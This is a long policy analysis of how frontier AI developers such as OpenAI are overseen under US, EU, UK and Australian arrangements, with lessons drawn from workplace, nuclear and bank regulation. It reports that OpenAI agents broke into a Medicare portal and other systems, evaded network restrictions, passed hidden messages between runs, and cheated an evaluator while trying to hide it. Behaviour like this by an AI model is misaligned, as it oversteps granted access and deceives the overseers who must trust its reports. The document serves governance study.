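President Trump announced a separate body, the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4, 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Trump described its job as coordinating the federal government's efforts to keep America in the lead, according to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026).

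Before the Force existed, the White House's National Cyber Director, Commerce, Treasury and the Pentagon all had a part in overseeing AI, and Gold found little agreement in the White House about which of them was responsible. The Force could settle that, but like President Obama's working group on chemical plants, it has to rely on departments' existing powers to demand documents or impose fines.

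The Force's best documented dealings with OpenAI concern the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do, a team to run those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the team. The Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering making it binding.

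Officials met the companies on December 3 and set dates, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report carried by CNA. By December 31, 2026, each company should have its internal team and outside auditor and announce how it will keep its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum standards for its controls, and will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

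Everyone who checks a company's compliance under the Accord works for the company, sits on its board or receives fees from it. ABC News noted in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the promises, and the December 3 milestones do not include a report to the government. The Accord also lacks a clear threat of harsher rules, which Ayres and Braithwaite thought self-regulation needs.

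### The state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. OpenAI is well above both thresholds. Section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code requires such a company to publish a safety framework and follow it. The company must also publish a report on each new frontier model and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments it has made of catastrophic risks from using its models internally.

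Section 22757.13 also requires companies to report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days of discovery. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The Act does not provide for inspectors or give any official the power to halt training or a release.

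In Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, the government approves a company's rules before enforcing them. California enforces a company's rules without approving them first, so a developer there could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

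Illinois's SB 315 goes further in one respect by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. Connecticut has a narrower law on whistleblowers and internal reporting of risks.

Legislators elsewhere tried to require outside checks and backed down. The first version of New York's bill included independent evaluation, but fierce opposition led to its removal. California's legislators added a similar duty in July 2025 and took it out before the final vote, so a developer there only has to disclose whether it used an outside evaluator. CSIS concludes that states have passed modest bills that mirror what the industry already does, and that more demanding ones have failed. That probably explains why the laws are so similar. It also means they may change developers' behaviour less than one might expect from the number of statutes.

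According to CSIS, the American state bills define catastrophic risk as harm on the scale of more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, whereas an OSHA inspector can cite an employer for one unguarded machine.

The federal government has tried to override these laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws and dropped it. The December 2025 order threatened to withhold federal money from states with "onerous" AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the state laws stand unless Congress or a court removes them. Unlike workplace safety, AI has no federal programme for the states to match, and the administration objects that the states do too much.

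### Europe, Britain and invited evaluators

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest formal powers over OpenAI's models. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The AI Office can demand documents under Article 91 and test a model under Article 92, with access to its source code if necessary. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market.

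Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million. California's maximum for a single violation equals about 26 minutes of that company's revenue.

CSIS finds that the European regime covers more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any American state law. But the Commission has had its enforcement powers over these models only since August 2026, so its enforcement style is not yet known. The duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market, so it is debatable whether they cover a model that never leaves the company.

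National authorities in EU countries supervise most AI products, but not the models inside them. The 2026 amendments, in force since July, postponed the duties for high-risk products to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the product. In proposing the amendments, the Commission also sought to move oversight of products that a company builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT, from national authorities to the AI Office. That would reduce the number of European regulators OpenAI deals with, but it would also remove a second regulator's check on those products.

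The UK AI Security Institute tests OpenAI's models because the company lets it. The institute is part of a government department, but no statute gives it power to demand a model, fine a developer or stop a release. Its influence comes from its expertise. Gold reports that it has three times CAISSI's staff and that many people consider it the world leader in testing AI. A developer could legally refuse it access, though the refusal would attract attention.

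Private evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, depend even more on the developer. When METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text. METR also investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, and published its findings the next month. Evaluators can see a good deal, possibly more than any American regulator. But a developer chooses its evaluators, decides what to show them, and can stop inviting them.

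### An OpenAI agent in a health portal

An incident in Australia shows how these arrangements work when something goes wrong. In June 2026, OpenAI was running an AI agent, a model that uses software to carry out tasks by itself, without the safeguards of its public products. The agent's task was to find out how much the government spent on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. After failing to get the data from one public body, it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public files. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information.

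Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post drawing on the Guardian's reporting, covers the later contacts. Dates here are in Australian time. OpenAI's own account uses American time, so it dates the access to June 18.

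| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent gains access to the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after reviewing billions of past runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public |
| September 11 | Agency staff read the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
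| September 15 | Staff confirm the weakness, and the agency notifies the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office, the national cyber security officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute have all now heard |
| September 22 | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |

OpenAI sent the email at least 29 days after its staff recorded the incident. It said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, but the government received no formal notice until about a week later. The government then took nine days to pass the news from the inbox that received it to the prime minister's office. Services Australia seems to have learned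 of the intrusion only because OpenAI reported it.

None of the laws described above clearly required OpenAI to report the portal case to anyone. California's Act had applied to the company for months, but its definition of a critical safety incident covers deaths and injuries, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk. Published accounts of the case describe none of these. The agent bypassed the Australian agency's controls, and nobody was hurt.

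New York's 72-hour reporting deadline was not yet in force. If it had applied, and if the incident had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report by August 15 at the latest, 26 days before the email. It would have owed that report to officials in New York, not to the government whose portal its agent had entered. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes death, serious harm to health or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of European laws protecting fundamental rights. An agent viewing unpublished statistics held by a government outside Europe would be hard to fit into that definition.

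Australian law was no clearer. The Privacy Act requires organisations to give notice of some breaches of personal information, but OpenAI's review had found none. HeadTopics, which reposts news coverage, reports in *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* that the agent broke no current law. But the federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and nobody has taken the question to court. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they currently decided whether to report such incidents and would welcome a legal duty to do so, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a Czech report based on Reuters.

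The portal was one of several Australian services that OpenAI's models had reached during training and testing. The company later listed a crime statistics service and a fire history service in New South Wales and a health reporting system in Victoria, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*. These services belong to different governments, and no law named a single place to report, so OpenAI would have had to work out whom to contact in each government.

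On November 10 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It plans to create an AI safety regulator with power to impose large penalties and to introduce a law in parliament in 2027. Reuters described a coming duty to report incidents, while EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out that the recommendations create no such duty and set no start date. Both accounts are fair, because the review asked officials only to "consider" mandatory reporting, but the prime minister promised more.

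Developers that report promptly may receive some protection from penalties, just as the packaging plant that admitted its dust problem received a reduced fine. This protection should matter even more for AI developers, because an agency that cannot detect intrusions itself has little to threaten a firm with if the firm doesn't report them.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet ran the review with several other bodies, including Services Australia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government did not publish the findings, so outsiders cannot judge how closely the review examined the agency's own delays.

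### Where claims overlap and where nobody has one

Oversight overlaps mostly in paperwork and testing, and its gaps are mostly in the company's internal work and in incidents too small to count as catastrophes.

| Subject | Who has a claim on OpenAI in December 2026 | Overlap or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | California and the EU; New York from January 2027 | Overlap: similar documents under different definitions |
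| Testing before release | CAISSI, the UK institute and private evaluators by consent; the EU AI Office by law | Overlap in the work, but no American body can insist on it |
| Reporting a catastrophe | California within 15 days, and the EU on a scale that depends on severity; New York within 72 hours from January 2027 | Overlap: several reports on different deadlines |
| Reporting an intrusion that injures nobody | Nobody clearly | Gap: the developer decides |
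| Telling a foreign government that an agent entered its systems | Nobody | Gap: state reports go to state offices |
| Models used only inside the company | California receives risk summaries; the Accord relies on the company's own controls | Gap: no official inspects the work |
| Independent audit | The Accord's auditor by the end of 2026; Illinois by law from 2028 | Gap until 2028: the audit is voluntary |
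| Blocking or withdrawing a model | Commerce through export controls; the Commission within the EU | Gap: no American power written for safety |
| Investigation after an incident | The FTC, the Justice Department and state attorneys general | Overlap: the Justice Department deconflicts only its own cases |
| Keeping the Accord's promises | The company's auditor and board committee | Gap: no public body has said it will check |

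## Which lessons from workplace regulation fail for AI developers?

No agency has enforced an AI safety law for long enough to let anyone study enforcement style at an AI developer, so applying what OSHA and the HSE have learned means arguing by analogy. A method that works in factories should work at OpenAI or Anthropic only if the conditions behind its success also hold there, and most do not.

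### Firms and injuries to count

Workplace agencies learn a lot by comparing firms. OSHA can see that one foundry has twice as many injuries as the others and send an inspector there, and researchers in California could match inspected workplaces with similar ones that had no inspection. A regulator of frontier developers would oversee perhaps half a dozen firms, each with its own methods, so it would struggle to tell what is normal.

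Having few frontier developers also has advantages. OSHA has one inspector for thousands of worksites, but an agency could keep several officials at every frontier developer all year, giving regulator and firm the constant contact that cooperation requires. The number of developers may not stay small, though. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that many more companies could compete if progress stops depending on pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of data that only rich companies can afford.

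The lack of injuries to count is a bigger problem. The average plant in Gray and Scholz's study had about 36 serious injuries a year, enough to show whether safety was improving. The American AI laws are mainly about disasters that kill dozens of people or more. A regulator could go ten years without one and still not know whether it had prevented any.

Bank regulators have a similar difficulty. Tarullo (2026), in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, points out that the EPA can measure the soot from a chimney, but nobody can check that a bank has no more than a 1% risk of failing. Regulators measure substitutes instead, mainly the capital a bank holds to absorb losses. For AI developers, the substitutes might be a model's scores on tests of dangerous abilities, or the number of times agents break out of a test environment.

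A substitute measure can look healthy while the risk it stands in for grows. Silicon Valley Bank reported capital well above the minimum before it collapsed in March 2023. The rules let it leave out losses on bonds it had not yet sold.

### What an inspector can see and judge

A workplace inspector can easily see an unguarded machine, but would probably not have understood the unauthorised traffic from OpenAI's agents in an afternoon's visit. Between May and July 2026, during internal training and testing, the agents got round network restrictions, passed messages between runs that were supposed to be separate, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), drawing on a report by a United Nations scientific panel, states that engineers noticed some of the traffic in May but did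 not understand its significance until an audit in July.

The agents also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. In the Canadian study of safety inspections, workers followed the rules until the inspector left. AI regulators may have to worry that the model, as well as the company, behaves differently under inspection.

Factory inspectors also benefit from settled standards. A machine guard that was good in 1985 is mostly still good today, but AI rules can go out of date before they take effect. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a law review note, describes this problem in SB 1047, a California bill that Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and cost over $100 million. Analysts expected the cost of that much computing to fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. The state could have changed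 the computing threshold but could not have lowered the cost threshold, so the law would have missed more and more of the models it was written for.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes starting instead with broad duties, such as reducing risks "to an acceptable level". A rule that prescribed today's method of training models to refuse harmful requests might lock in that method just as researchers found a better one. Regulators and independent evaluators would closely monitor how each developer met the broad duties, and more specific rules would follow as good practice emerged. Some duties can be specific from the start, such as which facts a developer must report about a model.

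Bank supervisors seem to be doing something similar. The Daily Record (2026), citing three unnamed sources, reports that supervisors are expected to rely on broad principles for now when they examine banks' use of AI, because the technology is changing faster than they can write rules.

Schuett and colleagues list the assumptions behind their proposal and say that anyone who rejects them may prefer more rules. They assume that developers know best how to invent safety practices but lack the incentive to invest enough in them. They also assume that regulators know too little to write detailed rules but can judge whether a company's own measures are adequate. They concede that developers' poor incentives could support either principles or rules, because companies may exploit vague principles but also game precise rules.

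The weakest assumption is that regulators can judge a company's measures. That takes expertise too, and much of that expertise is in the industry, which pays far more than a government can. Schuett and colleagues therefore want governments to build up their expertise urgently. If a legislature adopted the broad duties but postponed hiring experts, developers would in practice decide for themselves what was acceptable.

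Workplace inspectors also get help from the people in danger. A worker whose hands are near a machine's rollers has a strong reason to call OSHA, and complaints prompt many of its inspections. AI researchers have less reason to report a reckless experiment, because it puts them in no more danger than strangers in another country, and they may own shares in the company.

Some researchers do speak out. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who runs a team at Anthropic that tests safety measures, stayed but put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. An inspector could not tell from either warning where to look, and would need a more specific report, for instance that a team had run a certain test last week without its network controls.

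### Who gets hurt and who pays

Most people hurt in workplace accidents are employees. The victims, the evidence and the responsible manager are usually in one place, and the employer pays part of the cost through lost days and insurance. That share is the C in Gray and Scholz's formula, and it gives the firm some reason to prevent accidents even without an inspector.

AI can harm people who have never dealt with the developer. On April 7, 2026, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of five large banks to brief them on Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software weaknesses, according to Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. A criminal with a similar model could attack a bank anywhere. If strangers bear most of the damage, C is small and regulators have to rely more on penalties.

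American penalties are too small to deter large AI developers. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic made agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. That comes to about $1 million a minute, and California can seek at most $1 million for one violation of its AI law. OSHA's fines were also too small to deter large construction firms, but the American penalties for AI developers are far smaller relative to the size of the companies. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover is a serious sum for any company.

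An agency may have more influence over a firm that needs something from it. Tarullo notes that banks attend to supervisors' complaints more diligently while they await approval of a merger. A developer waiting for permission to release a model would have a similar reason to respond promptly to an agency's complaints, but no American agency has the job of granting that permission.

### Models that stay inside the company

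The detection threshold from the worked example on hidden violations applies to AI developers with two changes. In that example, a firm gained 2 by evading for one period and lost 2 in every later period if the agency caught it. Let G be the gain, L the loss per period, d the value the firm places today on a dollar next period, and q the chance that the agency catches one evasion. The firm cooperates if

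q × L × d/(1 − d) ≥ G

so the agency needs a chance of at least

q ≥ (G/L) × (1 − d)/d

Competition among developers can raise G, because skipping a month of safety tests may put a company ahead of its rivals. It can also lower d, because a company that expects the next two years to decide the race has little reason to care how a regulator will treat it in year five. The table uses invented payoffs to show the minimum chance of detection when L is 2.

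| Value of next period (d) | Evading gains 2 | Evading gains 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.6 | 67% | Not even certain detection is enough |

An agency can make up for a larger gain by raising L, but only if it has penalties that hurt.

For a released model, q is higher because users, independent researchers, journalists and competitors can all spot problems. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a model used only by employees lacks this outside scrutiny. An internal model may also be more dangerous than the public version, because companies often remove safeguards for their own researchers and the model may be able to change the company's code or launch training runs.

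Kwon and Casper show that California's and New York's laws do little to oversee models used inside the company that develops them. Both states require a developer to review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. Developers must send officials quarterly summaries but not the test results behind them, and officials have no independent way to check the summaries. Suppose a company assesses a model in January and then trains it further on the company's own code every day in February. By March the model may be much more capable, but the company decides whether any one change was big enough to report.

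A bill in the US Senate would let the Energy Department demand a developer's code, training data and models. But the department would first have to know the developer had something worth requesting, and the bill's ban on deployment applies only to models that leave the company. In Europe, Kwon and Casper think the AI Act probably covers most internal use, because a company that builds a model into a system for its own use puts that system into service. Even then, the detailed report on a model is due only when the company puts the model on the market.

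Employees may therefore be the only reliable source. California's Act protects employees responsible for managing catastrophic risks and requires large developers to give them an anonymous channel inside the company. New York's act has no equivalent. Nobody has measured q for internal models, but it is hard to believe it reaches 25%, let alone 75%.

The threshold also assumes that the firm knows it is breaking the rules. OpenAI did not understand for two months what its agents were doing, and fines cannot deter a company from something it has not noticed. A company that expects to be fined for whatever it finds may even look less carefully. An agency could address this by enforcing the duty to look for violations. Kwon and Casper suggest requiring companies to keep continuous, auditable records of changes to models, test results and incidents. An inspector who cannot recognise a dangerous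 model can still see that a month of records is missing, just as she can see that a machine has no guard.

### What dangerous industries offer

Reactors, oil platforms and chemical plants are more like AI developers than a packaging plant is. There are few of them, their accidents are rare but can be enormous, and the operator knows more than the inspector. Their regulators use methods that OSHA mostly lacks. Support for these methods comes largely from experience after disasters, and nobody has tested them in a trial like the ones on workplace inspections.

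The first method is the safety case, in which an operator argues in writing that an activity is acceptably safe and a regulator examines the argument. After the Piper Alpha fire, Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended requiring British offshore operators to submit one. An AI developer that wanted to test agents with internet access would have to argue that the agents could not break into other people's systems, support the argument with records of traffic and of attempts to break out, and state what finding would make it stop the test. Schuett and colleagues suggest requiring a safety case before a company deploys a new frontier model. For the reasons Kwon and Casper give, it would also need to come before heavy internal use.

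Safety cases do not require a detailed rulebook, so they suit a field without settled standards. Their value, however, depends on the evidence in them. Engineers know roughly how often a pump fails, but nobody has comparable figures for how reliably an AI model shows restraint. Regulators who could not judge the evidence might approve whichever company wrote the best document.

Another method is to station inspectors permanently on site. Kwon and Casper note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has inspectors at nuclear plants with live access to monitoring data, and Schuett and colleagues think some regulators might be based permanently in developers' offices. Placing ten officials at each of six developers would take sixty people, which is small for a national regulator but twice the staff of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. A resident official who saw the strange traffic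 at OpenAI in May might have asked about it sooner, or might have missed its meaning as the engineers did.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent access on the same terms as employees, and OpenAI followed. These evaluators will see much of what a resident inspector would see. However, Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that independent evaluators can warn but cannot stop anything.

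Reporting near misses partly solves the problem of counting. After OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had got into the systems of real organisations. Regulators could learn from such events long before a disaster. The raw numbers should be interpreted cautiously, because Anthropic ran this search only after a rival's disclosure, and a company that looks harder will find more. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites a proposal that developers decide in advance which events they must report, to avoid disputes afterwards.

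High-hazard regulators such as Britain's joint authority can also stop work, whereas OSHA must go to court to do so. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) proposed an AI authority that could investigate sites, require audits, name offenders and revoke licences where the law required them. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a power to stop counts only if somebody has used it or tested it under independent observation.

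Stopping work hurts an AI developer more than it hurts most firms. A factory that closes for a week loses a week's output, but a developer may lose its lead to rivals, so it will fight an order to stop and the regulator will hesitate to give one. Tarullo recounts a similar problem in early American bank regulation, when the federal office that chartered national banks could do little to a bank that broke the law except close it, and often let violations pass. In 1966 Congress let bank regulators order banks to stop particular practices, and in 1978 it gave them broader powers to fine. An AI regulator could likewise use smaller steps, such as cutting off agents' internet access or pausing one training run.

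### Supervising a few large firms

Supervision, the continuous oversight of a few firms by officials with regular access, is a distinct style of regulation. Tarullo, a former governor of the Federal Reserve, describes how it works in American banking. A dedicated team follows each of the largest banks all year, reads its internal reports, and talks to its managers about practices that no rule covers. Most of what supervisors tell a bank is not binding, but banks usually act on it, partly because a low rating raises their insurance premiums. In May and Winter's terms, this style is fairly informal, though supervisors can resort to coercion.

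According to Tarullo, banks need supervision because outsiders cannot tell how good their loans are and because banks can quickly take on new risks. Both reasons apply at least as much to AI developers. An official who is at a developer all year can also raise q without citing anybody, and can notice changes in a model between quarterly summaries.

The evidence on whether supervision works comes from banking and is moderately favourable. Tarullo judges that the published studies, taken together, suggest supervision has made the banking system safer, though they address different questions and their results are inconsistent. Most are by researchers with ties to a federal banking agency, because only those researchers can see the confidential ratings.

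Silicon Valley Bank shows how supervision can fail. The bank had quadrupled in size within a few years, and 94% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45% across the industry. It had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. For most of its last year, it had no chief risk officer. When the bank's models gave worrying results, managers changed the assumptions. Supervisors knew about some of this but moved slowly, and they paid more attention to the bank's risk management procedures than to the risk itself. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew over $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

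Supervisors of an AI developer could easily make the same mistake. They might confirm that a company had followed every step of its safety framework without asking what its agents were saying to each other. Tarullo warns against reading too much into cases like this one, because the public rarely hears about the failures that supervisors prevented, and hindsight makes reasonable decisions look foolish.

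AI supervisors would also have to decide for themselves, case by case, how much risk is acceptable. In Tarullo's account, bank capital rules now reflect a decision about how much risk society will accept in return for more lending, and supervisors stop banks from undermining that decision. Before the first binding capital rule in 1985, supervisors in effect made the decision themselves. Banking moved from principles to rules, as Schuett and colleagues recommend for AI, but Silicon Valley Bank failed after decades of rule-writing, so banking still needed good supervisors even with more detailed rules.

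Capture is the best-known weakness of cooperative enforcement. An AI supervisor would probably deal with a few firms in one industry, repeatedly send the same officials to them and hire from them. Grabosky and Braithwaite found fewer prosecutions among Australian regulators working under these conditions. Governments also use the developers' products and want the companies to succeed. Schuett and colleagues recognise the danger but still consider a collaborative relationship vital, because regulators need the companies' knowledge.

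Rotating supervisors between firms is the usual precaution, but even bank regulators don't always require it. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* includes a news item on a GAO letter, which repeated the GAO's concern that the FDIC didn't require rotation for the case managers on its supervisory teams. Rotation would be awkward in AI because an official who left the team supervising OpenAI would probably join one supervising a competitor, and she would still know OpenAI's secrets. Checking supervisors' work more closely also has a drawback, because efforts to direct and monitor them can, Tarullo argues, discourage the judgement that makes supervision valuable.

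*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) borrows from a different part of bank regulation: the buffers and stress tests that regulators added after the 2008 crisis to deal with risks that build up across many banks at once. The paper proposes similar buffers for risks that build up inside several AI developers at once, and a system for passing on reports of problems. It describes the similarity to banking as structural and offers the design for others to try out.

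### The dispute over analogies

Critics object most to comparisons with nuclear weapons. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field, gives the critics' reasons. Nuclear weapons are one narrow kind of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Inspectors can look for uranium, but software is easy to copy and hard to detect. Private companies lead AI research, the technology changes quickly, and people disagree about how dangerous it is.

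Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even if the two cases differ a great deal, because it can supply concepts, show what to avoid, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson. This is a fair defence of analogies as a source of ideas, but it does not show that any borrowed measure would make AI safer. The review also includes only works that make the nuclear comparison, so its sample leans towards people who think it helps.

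The objections are also weaker against comparisons with nuclear power plants, where the practice of using resident inspectors comes from. It matters less that software is easy to copy if the regulator is watching half a dozen known companies. The speed of change and the lack of agreement about the danger remain serious problems, because a regulator cannot judge a safety case without some idea of how much risk is acceptable.

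Another weakness of such comparisons is that researchers usually pick them by intuition. To address this, *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024), from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, scored US federal agencies on five measures. These included counts of words that impose restrictions in each agency's regulations and of terms for assessing risk and uncertainty, the share of staff with doctorates, and the largest fines on big companies.

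The EPA came first by a wide margin, followed by the Federal Reserve, and several other financial regulators scored highly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was in the top few per cent overall, though only around the middle for fines. OSHA is not on the survey's list of top agencies. This supports looking beyond workplace safety for models, but Anderson-Samways and colleagues stress that a high score is not an endorsement. They measured agencies' characteristics, not whether the agencies prevent harm. They also dropped a planned sixth measure, of how much each agency focuses on unlikely but catastrophic events, because they could not get valid results.

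## How could responsibility for one AI developer be divided?

In the summer of 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each published a plan for regulating the most capable AI models, according to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. All three wanted independent testing of these models before release and a single body to set standards and restrict access to dangerous models. They disagreed about who should run that body and how much power it should have. Members of Congress and advocacy groups have proposed other arrangements.

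### The company, the model or its uses

Agencies can share responsibility for the uses of an AI model, for the model itself, or for the company that develops it. If the law regulates uses, existing agencies can each keep their own field, with the drug regulator handling AI in medicine and bank regulators handling AI in lending. If the law regulates models, laboratories can divide up the tests. If it regulates the company, at least one body has to know what is happening throughout the company.

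Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, favour regulating the company. Their case against regulating uses relies on a 2025 Texas bill that would have made companies write an impact assessment for any AI system that materially affected access to a job, a loan or medical care. The bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Regulating users would also miss faults that arise in training. For example, a model that has learned to deceive people would probably deceive the firm using it too.

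A law that regulates AI models must define which ones it covers, and legislators usually do this by the amount of computing used in training. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed in September 2024, set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Around the time of the veto, OpenAI released o1, and much of its ability came from the time it spent reasoning before each answer. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many larger models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold.

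Computing is also hard to count. A company may use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a run that crashed, and a legislature would have to say whether that computing counts. Two states could easily give different answers, and one would then regulate a model that the other did not. Legislators could instead cover any model with dangerous abilities, but then a company could avoid regulation by not testing for them.

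Some dangers come from a developer as a whole rather than from any single model. A developer might let a spy copy a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its security. In another of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer has a very capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has such knowledge. Each may be fairly safe alone, but the two could be dangerous together. An official who tested one model at a time would miss this danger. Two agencies might also miss it if one handled biological risks and the other handled autonomous agents.

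Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks rather than drug makers. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug rarely becomes riskier through anything its maker does after it leaves the factory. They watch the whole bank, since a safe financial product can become risky overnight if the bank's procedures fail. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Legislators would rarely need to revise this threshold, because the list of big spenders changes more slowly than the models do. It would also exempt start-ups and let a small agency concentrate on a few firms.

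Spending is still a proxy for danger. A company that spent $300 million imitating its rivals could build a dangerous model and escape the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan would let legislators adjust the spending threshold, and they accept that some rules should apply to models. Their argument is stronger on which companies to regulate than on what inspectors should check, since someone still has to test the models.

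### Seven designs

Most proposals combine two or more of the designs in the table. Several of these designs appear in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, and in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

| Design | Who does what | Who proposes it |
|---|---|---|
| One federal agency | Sets standards and can block a release | Dario Amodei of Anthropic |
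| Industry-funded body | Developers pay for a body that reviews their models, and the government oversees it | Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind |
| Lead agency | Coordinates other agencies, which keep their own powers, and has to consult them | ARI mentions it as an option for testing |
| Division by function | Separate bodies write standards, test, punish and investigate | ARI allows for it |
| Division by hazard | Separate bodies handle cyberattacks, biological weapons and harm to consumers | ARI uses it only to accredit private verifiers |
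| Licensed private verifiers | The government licenses firms that examine developers | Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark; Dean Ball; the FRONTIER Act |
| Federal floor | Washington sets a minimum and states may demand more | ARI; Representative Lori Trahan since November 2026 |

Amodei's proposal is modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which has to certify an airliner's design before airlines can fly it. A developer would know whom to answer to, and one agency could look at all its models and its security together, as Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument requires. But no other agency would catch the regulator's mistakes. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A power to block releases also would not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

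Hassabis would model an AI oversight body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that American brokerage firms fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees. An industry-funded body could pay its staff better than a government could, which would help with the shortage of expertise. According to The Next Web, the new body would start with voluntary reviews. Any threat to impose harsher rules if those reviews failed would have to come from Congress.

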